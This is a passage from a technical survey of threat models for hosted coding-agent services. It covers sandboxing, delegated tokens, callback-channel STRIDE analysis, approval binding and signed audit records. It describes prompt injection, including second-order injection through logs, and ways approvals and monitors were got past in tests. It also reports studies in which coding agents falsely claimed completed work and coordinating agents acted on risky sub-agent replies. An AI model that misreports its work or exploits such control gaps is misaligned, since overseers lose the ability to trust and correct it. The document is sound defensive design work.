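One reason is that other firms use the same service, and Mira, though a legitimate user, should not have access to their tasks. In Pangolin Scale, anyone who can write to a particular storage location can submit a task. The system records a name with each submission, but only to identify the submitter. The operator has to set the storage permissions correctly, because nothing else controls who can submit.

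A user may also try to get more authority through the agent than she has herself. Podala Narasimha includes such an insider among the adversaries in his threat model. Suppose Mira isn't allowed to read her firm's payroll repository, but the agent's account is. She could ask the agent to summarise the payroll code. This involves no outsider or injection, since the agent is doing what an authenticated user requested.

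An honest user can also submit an attacker's text. If Mira pastes a customer's error report into her request, the report arrives under her login and sits in the prompt among her own words. Apache Magpie treats text as untrusted even on a private issue tracker, because an outside reporter may have written it, and it gives no weight to claims of identity inside the text. Its maintainers also describe how a text's origin can be lost when an agent copies a stranger's report into the tracker without recognising an instruction in it. A week later, another task reads the entry and follows the instruction. An entry is therefore not necessarily safe just because the project's own tool wrote it. The fix is to treat the entry as outside text every time an agent reads it, though the maintainers acknowledge that they have not yet connected the relevant filter everywhere.

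In all these cases, limits on Mira's account protect other people. They also protect Mira, because a thief with her password or a stranger whose text she pasted can do no more than her account allows.

### When an action needs two permissions

The payroll request is a confused-deputy problem, in which Mira uses the agent's authority. Podala Narasimha proposes delegated authority as a remedy, where an agent acting for a user presents the user's permissions along with its own. He relies on OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard for swapping one access token for another. In Mira's service, it would work as follows.

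1. Mira signs in, and the service obtains a token in her name.
2. A gateway outside the container exchanges it for a narrower token that names both Mira, as the person concerned, and the agent, as the party acting for her.
3. The service that receives a request with this token allows an action only if Mira and the agent both have permission for it.

The permitted actions are those that both Mira and the agent have permission to take. Suppose the agent's account serves many customers and has wide access but isn't allowed to merge anything.

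| Action | In U (Mira) | In A (agent) | In U ∩ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoicing repository | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open a pull request on it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Merge a pull request on it | Yes | No | No |
| Read the payroll repository | No | Yes | No |
| Open a pull request for another firm | No | Yes | No |
| Read the firm's website repository | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The intersection blocks the payroll request and the pull request for another firm. It also stops the agent from merging its own work, though Mira could merge it herself. But it still allows the agent to read the website's source code, which has nothing to do with tax rounding. An attacker could exploit that permission with an instruction hidden in a README. The grants for the task, G(T), should therefore be a proper subset of U ∩ A, and the gateway can issue a token for only those grants.

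The gateway must take the user's name from the service's record of the task, as the orchestrator should for the repository's name. Otherwise the agent runtime could name any user who had the permission it lacked. Podala Narasimha guards against the same problem when an agent contacts a cluster's control interface on a user's behalf, by restricting which users the agent may impersonate. The interface then applies the user's permissions and logs both the agent's and the user's identities, which helps an investigator see who requested what.

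Delegation is more common in designs than in running software. Pangolin Scale has designed it but not shipped it. hyperhive gives each agent its own account and token, which limits what one agent can reach. However, the agent's authority does not depend on who made the request, so anyone allowed to instruct an agent can use all of that agent's access.

### The agent runtime

In all seven models, the agent runtime may request things outside its sandbox, and another component or a person is supposed to decide on at least the most dangerous requests. The models differ in what they allow the agent to do on its own and in whether they classify it as trusted.

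Prasakis treats the agent as the adversary, whatever made it misbehave, and assumes it has full privileges inside the sandbox. Commey assumes a stronger adversary that knows the policy, controls the agent program as well as the model, and can plant files in the workspace before the session starts. Vyskočil and colleagues, Podala Narasimha and Pangolin Scale also treat the agent as untrusted.

Apache Magpie treats the model as a "semi-trusted executor" that generally follows instructions but can make mistakes or be steered by outside text. This differs little from the adversarial view where the agent interacts with the programs that enforce policy, because the maintainers assume that a steered agent can write any command and alter any file its sandbox lets it write. Elsewhere they depend on the model's cooperation. For example, a project's custom settings are not allowed to weaken the safety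 rules, but the model applies this restriction as it reads the settings, and no code enforces it. In one installation method, the agent itself checks that the downloaded version is the expected one. The maintainers do not guarantee that the model will follow its written instructions, so they require a person to confirm every change of state.

hyperhive takes the opposite position and describes the agent as "trusted code" whose input is untrusted. An agent can act as administrator inside its container and read its own access tokens. Its developers do not try to hide the tokens from it. They limit what each token can do, and a human operator merges the code. On their internal code host, the software enforces this by denying agents the right to merge their own changes. On outside hosts such as GitHub, it is only a procedure.

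This dispute is partly about wording. hyperhive also advises operators to imagine the agent doing the worst it can with everything it can reach, which is how an engineer would reason about an adversary. Its developers recognise that an injected instruction can turn the agent into a confused deputy, and their rule of thumb is never to give an agent access to anything the operator could not accept losing.

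Published threat models differ mainly in which credentials the agent may hold. Vyskočil and colleagues observe that a steered agent might leak the key it uses to reach its model, and conclude that such secrets must stay outside the space where the agent can move freely. SideKernel also keeps the agent's model credentials in a proxy on the host. A steered agent that can use a key only through a proxy can't misuse it after its container stops, but one that can read the key may send it to someone who will keep using it elsewhere until the operator revokes it. A narrow token limits the damage from such a leak but doesn't prevent the leak. Pangolin Scale withholds the infrastructure's credentials but gives the agent those that its task needs.

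A threat model's label for the agent is a rather poor guide to the controls placed on it. Pangolin Scale calls the agent untrusted but does not restrict where it connects. Prasakis calls it an adversary, yet SideKernel gives it write access to the user's current folder and automatically makes any network port the agent opens available on the host. He accepts these risks because he wants people to use the sandbox. In his informal survey of 68 people who use coding agents, about half had never used one.

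For a hosted service, the adversarial view seems better. The hyperhive position is reasonable if the operator who accepts the risk would also suffer the loss. Mira's operator would be accepting the risk on behalf of her firm, which may not know she has done so.

### A repository is both data and code

The repository's text enters the agent's prompt, and its code runs in the container. In practice, this gives the repository the powers of the runtime that works on it, although it cannot read or change anything by itself and, in principle, has no authority to instruct the agent.

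Some of its contents are obviously code. Build scripts turn the source into a working program and may run arbitrary commands. Hooks are programs that run automatically at set moments, such as when someone records a change. Dependencies are packages written by other people, and installing one can run its code before Mira's program uses it.

Other files look like data but control what programs do. A repository can contain settings that make the version-control program or a code editor run a command. An agent instruction file explains in prose how to build and test the project, and many agent programs load it into the prompt as standing instructions. A person who can edit that file can influence every later task without writing code.

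If the threat model already treats everything in the container as hostile, a hostile repository gives an attacker no new power there. It matters more after the session, because the agent's files remain and, as Commey points out, editors and other tools may later run some of them outside the sandbox. The threat model therefore can't assume that a file that was harmless in the container will stay harmless on Mira's laptop. Commey's prototype blocks writes to the version-control program's settings and requires a person to approve changes to many other files that tools are known to execute.

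hyperhive draws a distinction inside the container. It trusts the agent, but it runs certain builds under a separate account that can't read the agent's tokens, and it gives tests of outsiders' code a separate network. The code that an agent builds can therefore have less trust than the agent itself.

If the service trusts a repository because its owner is a paying customer, it also trusts everyone else who has supplied parts of it. Mira's firm owns the invoicing repository, but parts of it came from former employees, outside contributors and the maintainers of its dependencies.

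Apache Magpie's threat model treats a project's configuration as trusted because it enters only through a reviewed change. Issue reports and proposed changes are untrusted, whoever owns the project. If a maintainer opens a repository that has not adopted Magpie, a file in the same place is also untrusted, because opening a repository must not be enough to install an attacker's code. Only a person with collaborator status on the tracker may give instructions through it. The maintainers say they have temporarily stopped requiring an approving review for changes to Magpie's main branch, so their threat model includes an attacker who gets an unreviewed change into that branch.

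For Mira's service, this suggests loading agent instruction files from the reviewed main branch, even when the task concerns an unmerged proposal. Otherwise the proposal's author also controls the standing instructions for the agent that examines it. The same rule keeps the agent from rewriting the instructions for its next task.

Pinning, or recording a fixed version, helps with outside packages but has limits. Pangolin Scale checks the hash of each component before running it, which detects a later substitution. It does not detect a component that was malicious when the operator registered it, or a substitution where the attacker also replaced the recorded hash.

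### Model providers and tool servers

Vyskočil and colleagues point out that a model provider can read all the prompts and files that reach it, and could send malicious commands for the agent to run. They have no safeguard against this and place the provider's trustworthiness outside their threat model. They advise keeping the option of running a model on one's own machines.

The containment property covers such commands because they arrive as model output. It does not keep code confidential from the provider, because the task is allowed to send code there. Podala Narasimha counts this channel as a remaining risk and proposes limiting it through contracts and by keeping secrets out of the prompt. Apache Magpie approves providers for particular kinds of data and stops a task that would send private mail to a model not on the approved list. It still assumes that an approved provider keeps the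 data confidential.

An operator may not know which model did the work. Pangolin Scale's sealed record names the model that the task requested but contains no verified evidence of which model replied.

Tool servers are programs that give the agent extra operations, such as searching a bug tracker or reading a system's logs. Each describes its tools in ordinary language, and the model reads the description to decide when to use them. A tool server can therefore influence the agent before the agent calls it, and again through its replies. Podala Narasimha treats all replies as untrusted, along with descriptions from servers outside an approved registry. The adversary in his threat model can also run a server, or take over an approved one, and change its behaviour at any time.

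Approving a server once assumes that it will not change later, and that assumption can fail. The gateway in his design stores a hash of each tool's description and blocks the server if the description changes. A server could still change what it does without changing its description, so he also limits each server's credentials and network access. Apache Magpie uses two unpinned tool servers that follow their developers' latest code, and it disclaims protection against a malicious server that the user has installed.

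Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model*, which covers software for controlling agents, ranks the boundary between agent and tool as the most dangerous of its four boundaries. One risk it leaves open is that a tool may behave unsafely within its permitted scope. To the gateway, the call is an allowed request to an allowed tool, so protection has to come from limiting the tool's authority.

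### The models side by side

The table summarises each party's trust level in each threat model. "Not separate" means the model has no user distinct from the operator, and "not stated" means the model gives no clear trust level for that party.

| Model | Operator | User | Agent runtime | Repository | Model provider | Tool servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vyskočil and colleagues, Terok | Trusted with the host | Not separate; reviews the code | Untrusted | Untrusted as input | Outside the model | Not stated |
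| Podala Narasimha | Runs the trusted platform | Possible adversary | Untrusted | Untrusted as input | Outside the trust boundary | Need approval; replies untrusted |
| Commey, ZTAC | Trusted | Trusted as reviewer | Adversary | Possibly poisoned | A permitted destination | Not stated |
| Prasakis, SideKernel | Trusted to approve exceptions | Not separate | Adversary | Possible source of injection | A permitted destination | Not stated |
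| Apache Magpie | Trusted | Not separate | Semi-trusted | Trusted only after review | Trusted with approved data | Replies untrusted |
| Pangolin Scale | Adversary of the record | Anyone with storage access | Untrusted | Possible source of injection | Not stated | Not stated |
| hyperhive | Trusted; merges the code | Not separate | Trusted in its container | Untrusted as input | Not stated | Risk falls on the operator |

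The models are most consistent about outside text, which none of them treats as a source of authority. Users get the least coverage because few of the models describe a service that strangers share. A team building such a service will find more precedent for confining the agent than for separating customers from one another.

### What the models leave out

A threat model also declares which attacks it does not address, and these exclusions can matter as much as its promises.

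- Vyskočil and colleagues exclude escapes from the container or virtual machine, a compromised host, and a dishonest model provider.
- Podala Narasimha excludes attacks on the model's training, the safety of what the model tells people, and the security of the service that runs it.
- Commey excludes kernel and sandbox escapes, covert channels, secrets encoded in permitted traffic, attempts to overload the broker, and a reviewer whom a misleading description persuades. He also leaves out files already in the workspace that a developer's tools would execute without any action by the agent.
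- Prasakis has no formal list, but accepts that the agent may destroy anything in the shared folder and may expose malicious services to the host.
- Apache Magpie excludes a malicious operator, agent program or model provider, physical access to the machine, and flaws in the sandbox that the agent program supplies.
- Pangolin Scale excludes escapes from the container, an operator who signs false records, and the correctness of the agent's work. It has not built any filtering of outbound traffic.
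- hyperhive does not protect an agent's credentials from the agent, and does not narrow the tokens for outside services that an operator supplies.

Excluding kernel escapes is easier to justify on a laptop than on a shared server. An agent that escapes from Terok on a developer's own machine reaches that developer's files, whereas an escape on the host that runs Mira's container could expose other customers' tasks. Podala Narasimha does include escapes among his threats and asks for stronger isolation than an ordinary container wherever an agent runs code it has generated, but he concedes that the isolation software may also have flaws.

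The assumption about reviewers matters more than its place in these lists suggests. Vyskočil and colleagues rely on the user to inspect code before it reaches the real repository, and admit that this is hard, especially if the agent is hiding something. Apache Magpie's maintainers assume a competent reviewer acting in good faith. They concede that a reviewer who approves everything has in effect created an autonomous system, which they exclude. Microsoft lists unsafe approvals under time pressure among its remaining risks.

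Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against ZTAC. Of these, 58 were blocked, 14 ended with a request waiting for a reviewer, and 2 succeeded. Both successes hid a secret in traffic to a permitted destination, a kind of attack his threat model excludes. The reviewer never responded to the 14 requests in his tests. In real use, somebody would have to answer them, and for most of them a wrong answer could let the attack through.

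A threat model can reasonably exclude a risk if something else covers it. Apache Magpie assigns sandbox flaws to the supplier of the agent program, and Pangolin Scale leaves outbound traffic to the operator's own firewall. Mira's operator, assembling a service from parts like these, should list the component or person responsible for each excluded risk. If none is listed for the risk of a deceived reviewer, Mira is probably that reviewer, and she should know about the gap before she approves the patch.

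## A worked threat analysis of the callback

An operator can remove a container's credentials and internet access, and the agent can still edit files and run tests. But the agent has to send its results out, so the callback stays open for as long as the task runs. The callback carries data from the agent runtime, the least trusted part of the system, to the orchestrator, one of the most trusted. The orchestrator can write to every customer's records and open pull requests on every customer's repository.

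GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how the company secures agents that run in its automation service. Its engineers assume that an agent will try to "abuse legitimate channels to perform unwanted actions", and the callback is such a channel. Blocking other channels does not protect the callback, so the orchestrator has to protect it through how it handles each message.

### Six messages from one task

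Mira's task sends the orchestrator six kinds of message.

1. Fetch the task. The agent program starts with an address and a token, and asks for Mira's request.
2. Report status, such as "running tests".
3. Stream logs, which contain the output of the commands.
4. Ask for approval. Suppose the fix needs a newer version of the rounding library, and the firm wants a person to agree to such changes.
5. Submit the patch.
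6. Declare completion, with a short summary for Mira.

Many services merge the last two, but they are easier to analyse separately because the orchestrator handles them differently. The table applies STRIDE to all six messages. Spoofing, repudiation and flooding threaten every message in much the same way, so they appear once at the top. The other rows give the most serious threats to each message.

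| Message | Threat | Asset at risk | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | Spoofing: another task's container poses as Mira's | Orchestrator's database | Take the task's identity from the token |
| All six | Repudiation: nobody can establish what the container sent | Audit record | Record each message outside the container before acting on it |
| All six | Denial of service: too many messages, or huge ones | Other users' tasks | Limit size, rate and total |
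| Fetch the task | Information disclosure: the reply contains another customer's request or a reusable credential | Other users' tasks, credentials | Return only this task's fields, and only once |
| Report status | Tampering: a cancelled task goes back to "running" | Orchestrator's database | Accept only listed changes of state |
| Report status | Denial of service: endless "still working" reports keep a machine occupied | Compute budget | Set a deadline that no report can extend |
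| Stream logs | Information disclosure: a log line contains a password from the clone | Credentials, source code | Remove known secrets; restrict who reads logs |
| Stream logs | Elevation of privilege: log text runs as code in Mira's browser | Other tasks on Mira's account | Display logs as plain text |
| Ask for approval | Spoofing: the container answers its own request | Real repository | Accept answers only from a logged-in person, through another interface |
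| Ask for approval | Elevation of privilege: the container uses an approval for a different action | Real repository | Bind each approval to one exact action |
| Submit the patch | Tampering: the content changes after Mira reviews it | Real repository | Identify the patch by its hash |
| Submit the patch | Elevation of privilege: the patch alters files that a build server executes | Credentials, real repository | Require separate consent for those files |
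| Declare completion | Tampering: the report claims success for unfinished work | Real repository | Check the result outside the container |
| Declare completion | Tampering: a repeated message charges Mira twice | Orchestrator's database | Make repeats harmless |

When the container fetches the task, the danger lies in the orchestrator's reply. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that runs each agent job in a small virtual machine. It serves the start-up settings once and then closes that channel, so code that reaches the machine later, such as an installed package, cannot request them. The system also requires separate consent before a patch may change automation scripts, version-control settings or credential files.

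### A token for one task and one audience

When the orchestrator creates Mira's container, it issues a token for her task alone. The token has an expiry time and an audience, meaning the service meant to accept it. Podala Narasimha recommends both limits for agents that run in clusters. Because of them, the code host won't accept Mira's callback token, and by tomorrow the token will have expired.

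The orchestrator looks up the token in its own records to find the task's number, owner and repository. The messages have no field for a task number, and the orchestrator rejects any message that includes one. It could accept the field and check it against the token, but a developer might later write code that uses the field without checking it. Hardy's compiler became a confused deputy through a similar later change.

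This kind of token works for whoever presents it, and it travels with every message, so it can end up in another program's log. Commey avoids this by giving each container a private key, which the container uses to sign its requests but never sends. His broker derives the container's identity from the matching public key, so a container cannot claim an identity without the right private key.

Neither method identifies the program that wrote a message. The agent program, a test and a package's install script all run in the same container, and any of them may be able to read the token or key. Pangolin Scale keeps its callback key out of the environment variables that the agent's processes inherit, which prevents an agent from printing the key into a log by accident. The operator should still assume that a process that searches for the key could find it, and should grant the key only permissions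 that are acceptable for the agent runtime as a whole.

### What one leaked token exposes

Some invented numbers show how much the choice of token matters. Suppose the service always has 200 tasks running and each lasts 30 minutes, so 400 new tasks start every hour. In one design, all containers share a permanent token. In the other, each task has its own token, valid for 30 minutes. One token leaks, and the operator notices three days later.

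| | Shared permanent token | Token per task, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed at the moment of the leak | 200 | 1 |
| Tasks exposed over three days | 200 + (400 × 72) = 29,000 | 1 |
| Exposure in task-minutes | 200 × 4,320 = 864,000 | At most 30 |
| Running tasks that fail if the operator revokes the token | 200 | At most 1 |

A leak is also much more likely to matter in the shared design. If one task in 10,000 leaks its token, the probability that at least one of the 29,000 tasks leaks the shared token is 1 − 0.9999^29,000, or about 94%. In the per-task design, the same leak rate produces about three leaks in three days, each exposing one task for the rest of its half hour.

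Even without a leak, each of the 200 containers can use the shared token to send messages for any of the other 199 tasks. The orchestrator cannot detect any of the resulting 200 × 199 = 39,800 forbidden combinations of sender and task.

Some tasks run for longer than 30 minutes, which complicates the use of per-task tokens. If a container can exchange an old token for a new one, a thief with a stolen token can do the same and keep access until the task ends. The orchestrator should therefore renew tokens only while the task is running, and stop at a fixed deadline. Even if a stolen token expires quickly, the thief can read Mira's request or submit a false patch before it does.

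### Allowed changes of state

Even when a message has a valid token, the orchestrator should check that the task's current state allows it. For example, it should refuse a patch that arrives after Mira has cancelled the task, even though the patch comes from the right sender. The simplest way to do this is to list the permitted state changes and who may cause each one, and refuse everything else.

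| From | To | Who may cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued | Running | Orchestrator |
| Running | Waiting for approval | Agent runtime |
| Waiting for approval | Running | Mira, or the orchestrator when the request expires |
| Running | Submitted | Agent runtime, with a patch |
| Submitted | Checking | Agent runtime, by declaring completion |
| Checking | Passed or failed | Orchestrator |
| Any unfinished state | Cancelled | Mira, or the orchestrator at the deadline |

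The agent runtime cannot move the task to "passed". It can report that the tests pass, but the orchestrator treats this as part of the summary.

Even with a correct list, the orchestrator can overwrite a state that changed after it checked. Suppose it reads the state as "running", Mira then cancels, and the orchestrator writes "submitted" over her cancellation. To prevent this, the orchestrator must check and change the state in one indivisible step. Commey fixed a similar flaw in his approval store, where a reviewer's program working from an old copy could have restored an approval that a container had already used. He now locks the store for the whole operation.

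### Replayed messages and honest retries

In a replay, someone sends a copy of an earlier valid message. Commey's broker requires each request to contain a timestamp and a nonce, a random number that the sender uses once. By default, it rejects any request whose timestamp is outside a 30-second window or whose nonce it has already received within that window. The nonce check blocks copies sent during those 30 seconds, and the time limit means the broker doesn't have to store every nonce forever. The broker also writes each nonce to disk before it accepts the request, so that a restart doesn't erase the record and let a recent copy through.

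Replay protection mainly stops someone who has copied a message without obtaining the key. It does little against the agent runtime itself, which can sign any number of fresh messages.

The orchestrator also has to allow for legitimate retries. If the network fails after Mira's patch arrives but before the orchestrator replies, the agent program will send the patch again. The retry needs a new nonce, so the nonce check won't identify it as a duplicate. A separate message number solves this. The orchestrator stores its reply to message 14, and if message 14 arrives again with the same content, it returns the stored reply without opening another pull request.

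### Strict formats and limits on use

The orchestrator should define exactly which fields each message may contain, and the type and maximum length of each field. Ghosh's host software accepts at most 1 MiB per message, parses the contents strictly and checks every file path, even when the message comes from his own helper program inside the virtual machine.

A patch is harder to check because at least two programs read it. Ghosh fuzzed his patch checker, running it on large numbers of generated inputs, and found patches that it read differently from git. The checker had relied on both programs agreeing about which file a patch affects. He fixed this by making it reject the ambiguous patches. Before writing anything, his system also gets the list of files git would change and compares it with its own.

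File names that agents supply need similar care. In hyperhive, the dashboard turns a file path in an agent's message into a clickable link only if the path passes the same checks used by the program that opens the files. One of these checks rejects symbolic links, so an agent cannot use one in its own folder to expose another agent's file.

Limits on rate and total use protect the service from accidental failures as well as attacks. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm because they need no adversary. He proposes budgets for tool calls, changes, model use and spending, together with a circuit breaker that stops the agent and alerts a person after repeated failures or refusals. In Mira's service, the limits should apply to each customer as well as each task, because a customer could otherwise avoid them by starting more tasks.

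Requests for approval need the tightest limit because they use up a person's attention. Ghosh allows each virtual machine 16 pending requests and 30 new ones a minute. These limits protect the software, but they allow far more requests than a reviewer could read carefully.

### No action chosen by the agent's text

If a status message can include an address from which the orchestrator fetches a large log, the agent runtime can make the orchestrator contact any address it chooses, including internal services that the container cannot reach. The orchestrator should instead choose a storage location for the log and let the container upload to it.

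The same reasoning applies to commands, repository names and lists of people to notify. hyperhive applies it inside its own control software, where a small program with full system privileges carries out a fixed list of operations for a less privileged one. None of these operations lets the caller supply a command to run. The operation that reloads the web gateway hard-codes the gateway's name, following the rule that the target must be "a constant the caller can't supply".

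Agents also give reasons for their requests, and these can help a reviewer. Commey's broker logs and displays the stated reason but never uses it to authorise anything.

GitHub's service applies the rule to a whole run. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* says that the agent has read-only permissions and that a gateway only records the operations the agent requests. A separate program with greater privileges later validates and executes them. Whoever writes the workflow chooses which operations are available and how many the agent may request, for example three pull requests in a run. GitHub processes the requests after the agent has exited, so the agent cannot learn from a refusal and try again in the same run. GitHub can also remove secrets and web addresses from the text of the requests. This process doesn't guarantee human review, because GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that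 some configurations merge pull requests automatically.

### Approving one exact action

When Mira approves the new library version, the orchestrator must ensure that this is what happens. Commey's approvals expire after ten minutes and work only once. He originally tied each one to the parameters of the request, such as a file's name, but a name can come to refer to a different file between the approval and the action. In his test, an approval to read a test certificate let the container read a file of passwords. He fixed this by tying the approval to the file itself. A related flaw allowed new content into a commit after the reviewer had approved it, so approvals for commits now also cover the state of the repository.

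Podala Narasimha ties an approval to a hash of the tool and its arguments. Kumar (2026) uses a hash of the whole action in the threat model for *AegisAgent*, a program that controls agents' actions. Commey's experience suggests that such a hash protects only what it covers. For Mira's approval, it should cover the library's name, its exact version and the hash of the package, because a name and version number don't guarantee what the package contains.

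Kumar also wants the approval screen to show the reviewer the same data that goes into the hash, so that a harmless-sounding description cannot hide a different action. If the reviewer answers through a chat program, Kumar's gateway checks the program's signature and whether the reviewer has the necessary role. The agent's owner may still be able to approve a risky action alone unless the operator requires two approvers.

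### Who contacts whom

So far, the container has called the orchestrator. The contact can also run the other way, or both sides can use a shared queue.

| Arrangement | Advantage | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Container calls orchestrator | Results arrive at once | A service that every container can contact at any time |
| Orchestrator polls container | The orchestrator sets the pace and needs no open port for containers | A server inside the container, and the orchestrator's code for reading replies |
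| Shared queue | The two sides never connect directly | The queue's permissions, and everyone who can write to it |

In both *Orchard* (2026) and *Airlock* (2026), the outside component starts the connection. Each container in *Orchard* runs a small web server that receives commands from the orchestrator. In *Airlock*, a supervisor outside the sandbox connects to a broker inside it over an encrypted link, and the broker proves its identity with a certificate. The certificate matters because a finished container's address may later belong to a different container.

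Polling adds modest load and delay. If the orchestrator polls each of 200 containers every ten seconds, it makes 20 requests a second and learns of a result about five seconds late on average. The orchestrator still has to read whatever the container sends back, and a hostile reply can be malformed, enormous or endless. Ghosh therefore fuzzes the host program that reads replies, to check that it finishes promptly and stays within its limits whatever the virtual machine sends.

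With a queue, authentication depends on storage permissions. Pangolin Scale accepts new tasks through one, so it has no open port for outsiders to attack. If Mira's service used a queue for callbacks, each container should be able to write only to its own part of the queue. The orchestrator should identify the task by which part the message is in and ignore any name inside the message.

Polling seems slightly safer for a service with many customers, since a container cannot open a connection to the orchestrator. The difference is small compared with the effect of the other controls, because all three arrangements deliver text that the agent runtime wrote.

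### True sender, false report

A message can have a valid token, a fresh nonce and the right format, and still be false. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents, and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. One agent reported that it had repaired a database's set-up, but its code discarded every database command. The user discovered this after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

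*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file, even though reading one distinctive line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

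These rates may not apply to Mira's task. Reviewing many files encourages shortcuts that fixing one test does not, and Yang and colleagues counted a report as unfaithful if it contained even one unsupported claim. But both studies found false reports without an attacker, so an orchestrator that relies on agents' reports will make mistakes in ordinary use.

Admissions of failure may be more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built other agents, the evidence didn't support nine of the final reports, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. The numbers are small, and a hostile runtime could also lie about failure, perhaps to get another attempt. Still, a service could reasonably stop a task when the agent reports failure, but require evidence before marking it as successful.

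Another model can check the agent's report for false claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares a report with the record of the agent's actions. It scored 93.06% on a measure that balances performance on faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 percentage points higher than simply asking the same model. This could catch many unintentional errors. But if the record also arrived by callback, a hostile runtime could have forged it to match the report.

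### Where the text goes next

Reports can also cause harm when someone reads them. The log page needs to show the agent's text without running any code in it, and it may need to hide secrets. Pangolin Scale removes known secrets from its logs by searching for their exact text, so it misses secrets that a program has encoded. Operators should therefore keep logs private even after this filtering.

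Mira reads the summary before the patch, so the summary may shape what she looks for. Podala Narasimha lists misleading summaries among the risks his design leaves open, and says only the quality of review can control them. The dashboard can help by showing facts the orchestrator established itself, such as the list of changed files, above anything the agent wrote.

Some services also use a model to sort alerts or investigate incidents. If that model reads the agent's logs, text that a stranger put in a README can pass through the agent's output into the security team's tools. Kumar calls this second-order prompt injection. In his design, ordinary code makes all decisions about alerts. The only model in the monitoring system writes reports after an incident and has no tools or authority, so an injected request to lower an alert's severity would appear in a report but wouldn't affect the alert.

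### Trust passed between agents

Suppose the service divides Mira's task between two agents. A sub-agent in one container reads the library's documentation and sends a summary through the orchestrator to a second agent, which writes the patch. If the orchestrator presents the summary as its own instruction, text written by a stranger gains the orchestrator's authority without anyone having checked it.

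Kumar prevents this by giving each run the lowest trust level of anything it has read. Software outside the agent assigns the levels, based on authenticated sources. Suppose a stranger's text has level 0, reviewed code level 1 and Mira's request level 2. If the sub-agent reads all three, its summary has level

> min(0, 1, 2) = 0.

A summary from one agent doesn't become more trustworthy when the orchestrator relays it to a second agent, because the orchestrator has added no evidence. The second agent should receive the summary as quoted material from a named source, and the summary should not expand the second task's permissions. The orchestrator can raise the trust level only for information it has verified. For example, it might look up a version number in the package registry and pass on only that number.

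Models are poor at applying such a rule themselves. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested 16 combinations of model and agent program in which a coordinating agent consulted sub-agents, one of which had a risky goal. Even when another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the coordinating agent acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average (range 48.0% to 100%). Swapping the sub-agents' model-family labels nearly tripled how often the coordinating agent obtained the risky response. Hiding the labels was the most consistent of three defences. Another model judged these runs. Acting on the risky response did not always lead to harm, so the figures measure misplaced trust more than damage.

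Smyth and colleagues quote a related admission by Anthropic that its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A false report can therefore reach Mira under the name of an agent that did not write it.

### Checking success outside the container

The orchestrator needs evidence of success that does not come from the agent runtime. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service for training agents, places the programs that grade the work inside the trusted boundary and the code that models write outside it. Mira's service could do something similar.

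1. The orchestrator stores the patch and computes its hash.
2. It starts a fresh container with no callback token and no network, and applies the patch to a clean copy of the repository.
3. It runs the tests from the reviewed main branch, so that a patch cannot pass by deleting the failing test. If the patch changes any tests, the dashboard points this out to Mira.
4. A program outside the container records the result alongside the patch's hash.

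The hash matters because agents sometimes test one version and submit another. In *AgentSWE*, four of the six unsupported reports in one group of tasks said that code worked or had passed a check, although the final version had never run.

The tests in this check run the agent's code, which might interfere with the program that reports the result. A stronger check for the invoicing program would send it a list of invoices and compare the totals outside the container, where the patch cannot affect the comparison. This would still cover only the invoices on the list.

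### Signed records of what crossed the boundary

Ghosh's Tracekit Box is an attempt to produce a better record than the streamed logs, which come from the agent runtime itself. Its virtual machine has no network card, and commands, outside connections and patches pass through a few channels that the host controls. A separate signing program that the agent cannot reach decides whether to allow each action and signs a record of the decision. The records form a hash chain, like Pangolin Scale's, that anyone with the exported file can check.

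In the records, Ghosh labels the host's settings, the task and human approvals as trusted, and observations that depend on the virtual machine's messages as untrusted. If the system cannot save an important record, it stops the virtual machine and notes the loss. Otherwise, a reader could not tell whether an action never happened or was just not recorded.

Commey's broker records its authorisation before an action and the outcome afterwards. If it cannot record the authorisation, the action doesn't happen. By the time it records the outcome, the action has already taken effect, so if that write fails, the broker can only report the failure.

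A demonstration run of Tracekit Box produced 102 signed records, including decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections, and the file passed verification. But the signing program ran under the same user account as the rest of the host software, so another program on that account could have forged records. The system also doesn't record each process that a command starts inside the virtual machine. For Mira, such a record could establish that her container submitted a particular patch at a particular time, but Ghosh says it would not establish that the patch was correct.

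### What analysis on paper misses

Commey's design included many of the controls described above, but he still found eight flaws in it while building attacks and reviewing the code. His existing attacks had missed them all. Seven were the kind the design was meant to prevent, where a check approves a name and a later step acts on something else. They were in checks he had treated as internal. In one case, the text of a file name became part of the sandbox's rules and loosened them. A STRIDE table would probably not have revealed this, because the diagram it is based on has no boundary at that point.

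Ghosh's fuzzing produced nine findings, all in code designed with a hostile agent in mind. His 13 end-to-end checks pass, but they are scripted, and he reports no trial in which a capable agent tried to escape. Kumar rates the remaining risk of most threats as low, which is a judgement about the design.

The table for Mira's task has the same limits. It contains only the threats its author thought of, and lists each control as if the code implemented it correctly. It also doesn't show how often each threat occurs, or whether Mira will read the sixth approval request of the afternoon as carefully as the first.

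## How deployed designs enforce containment

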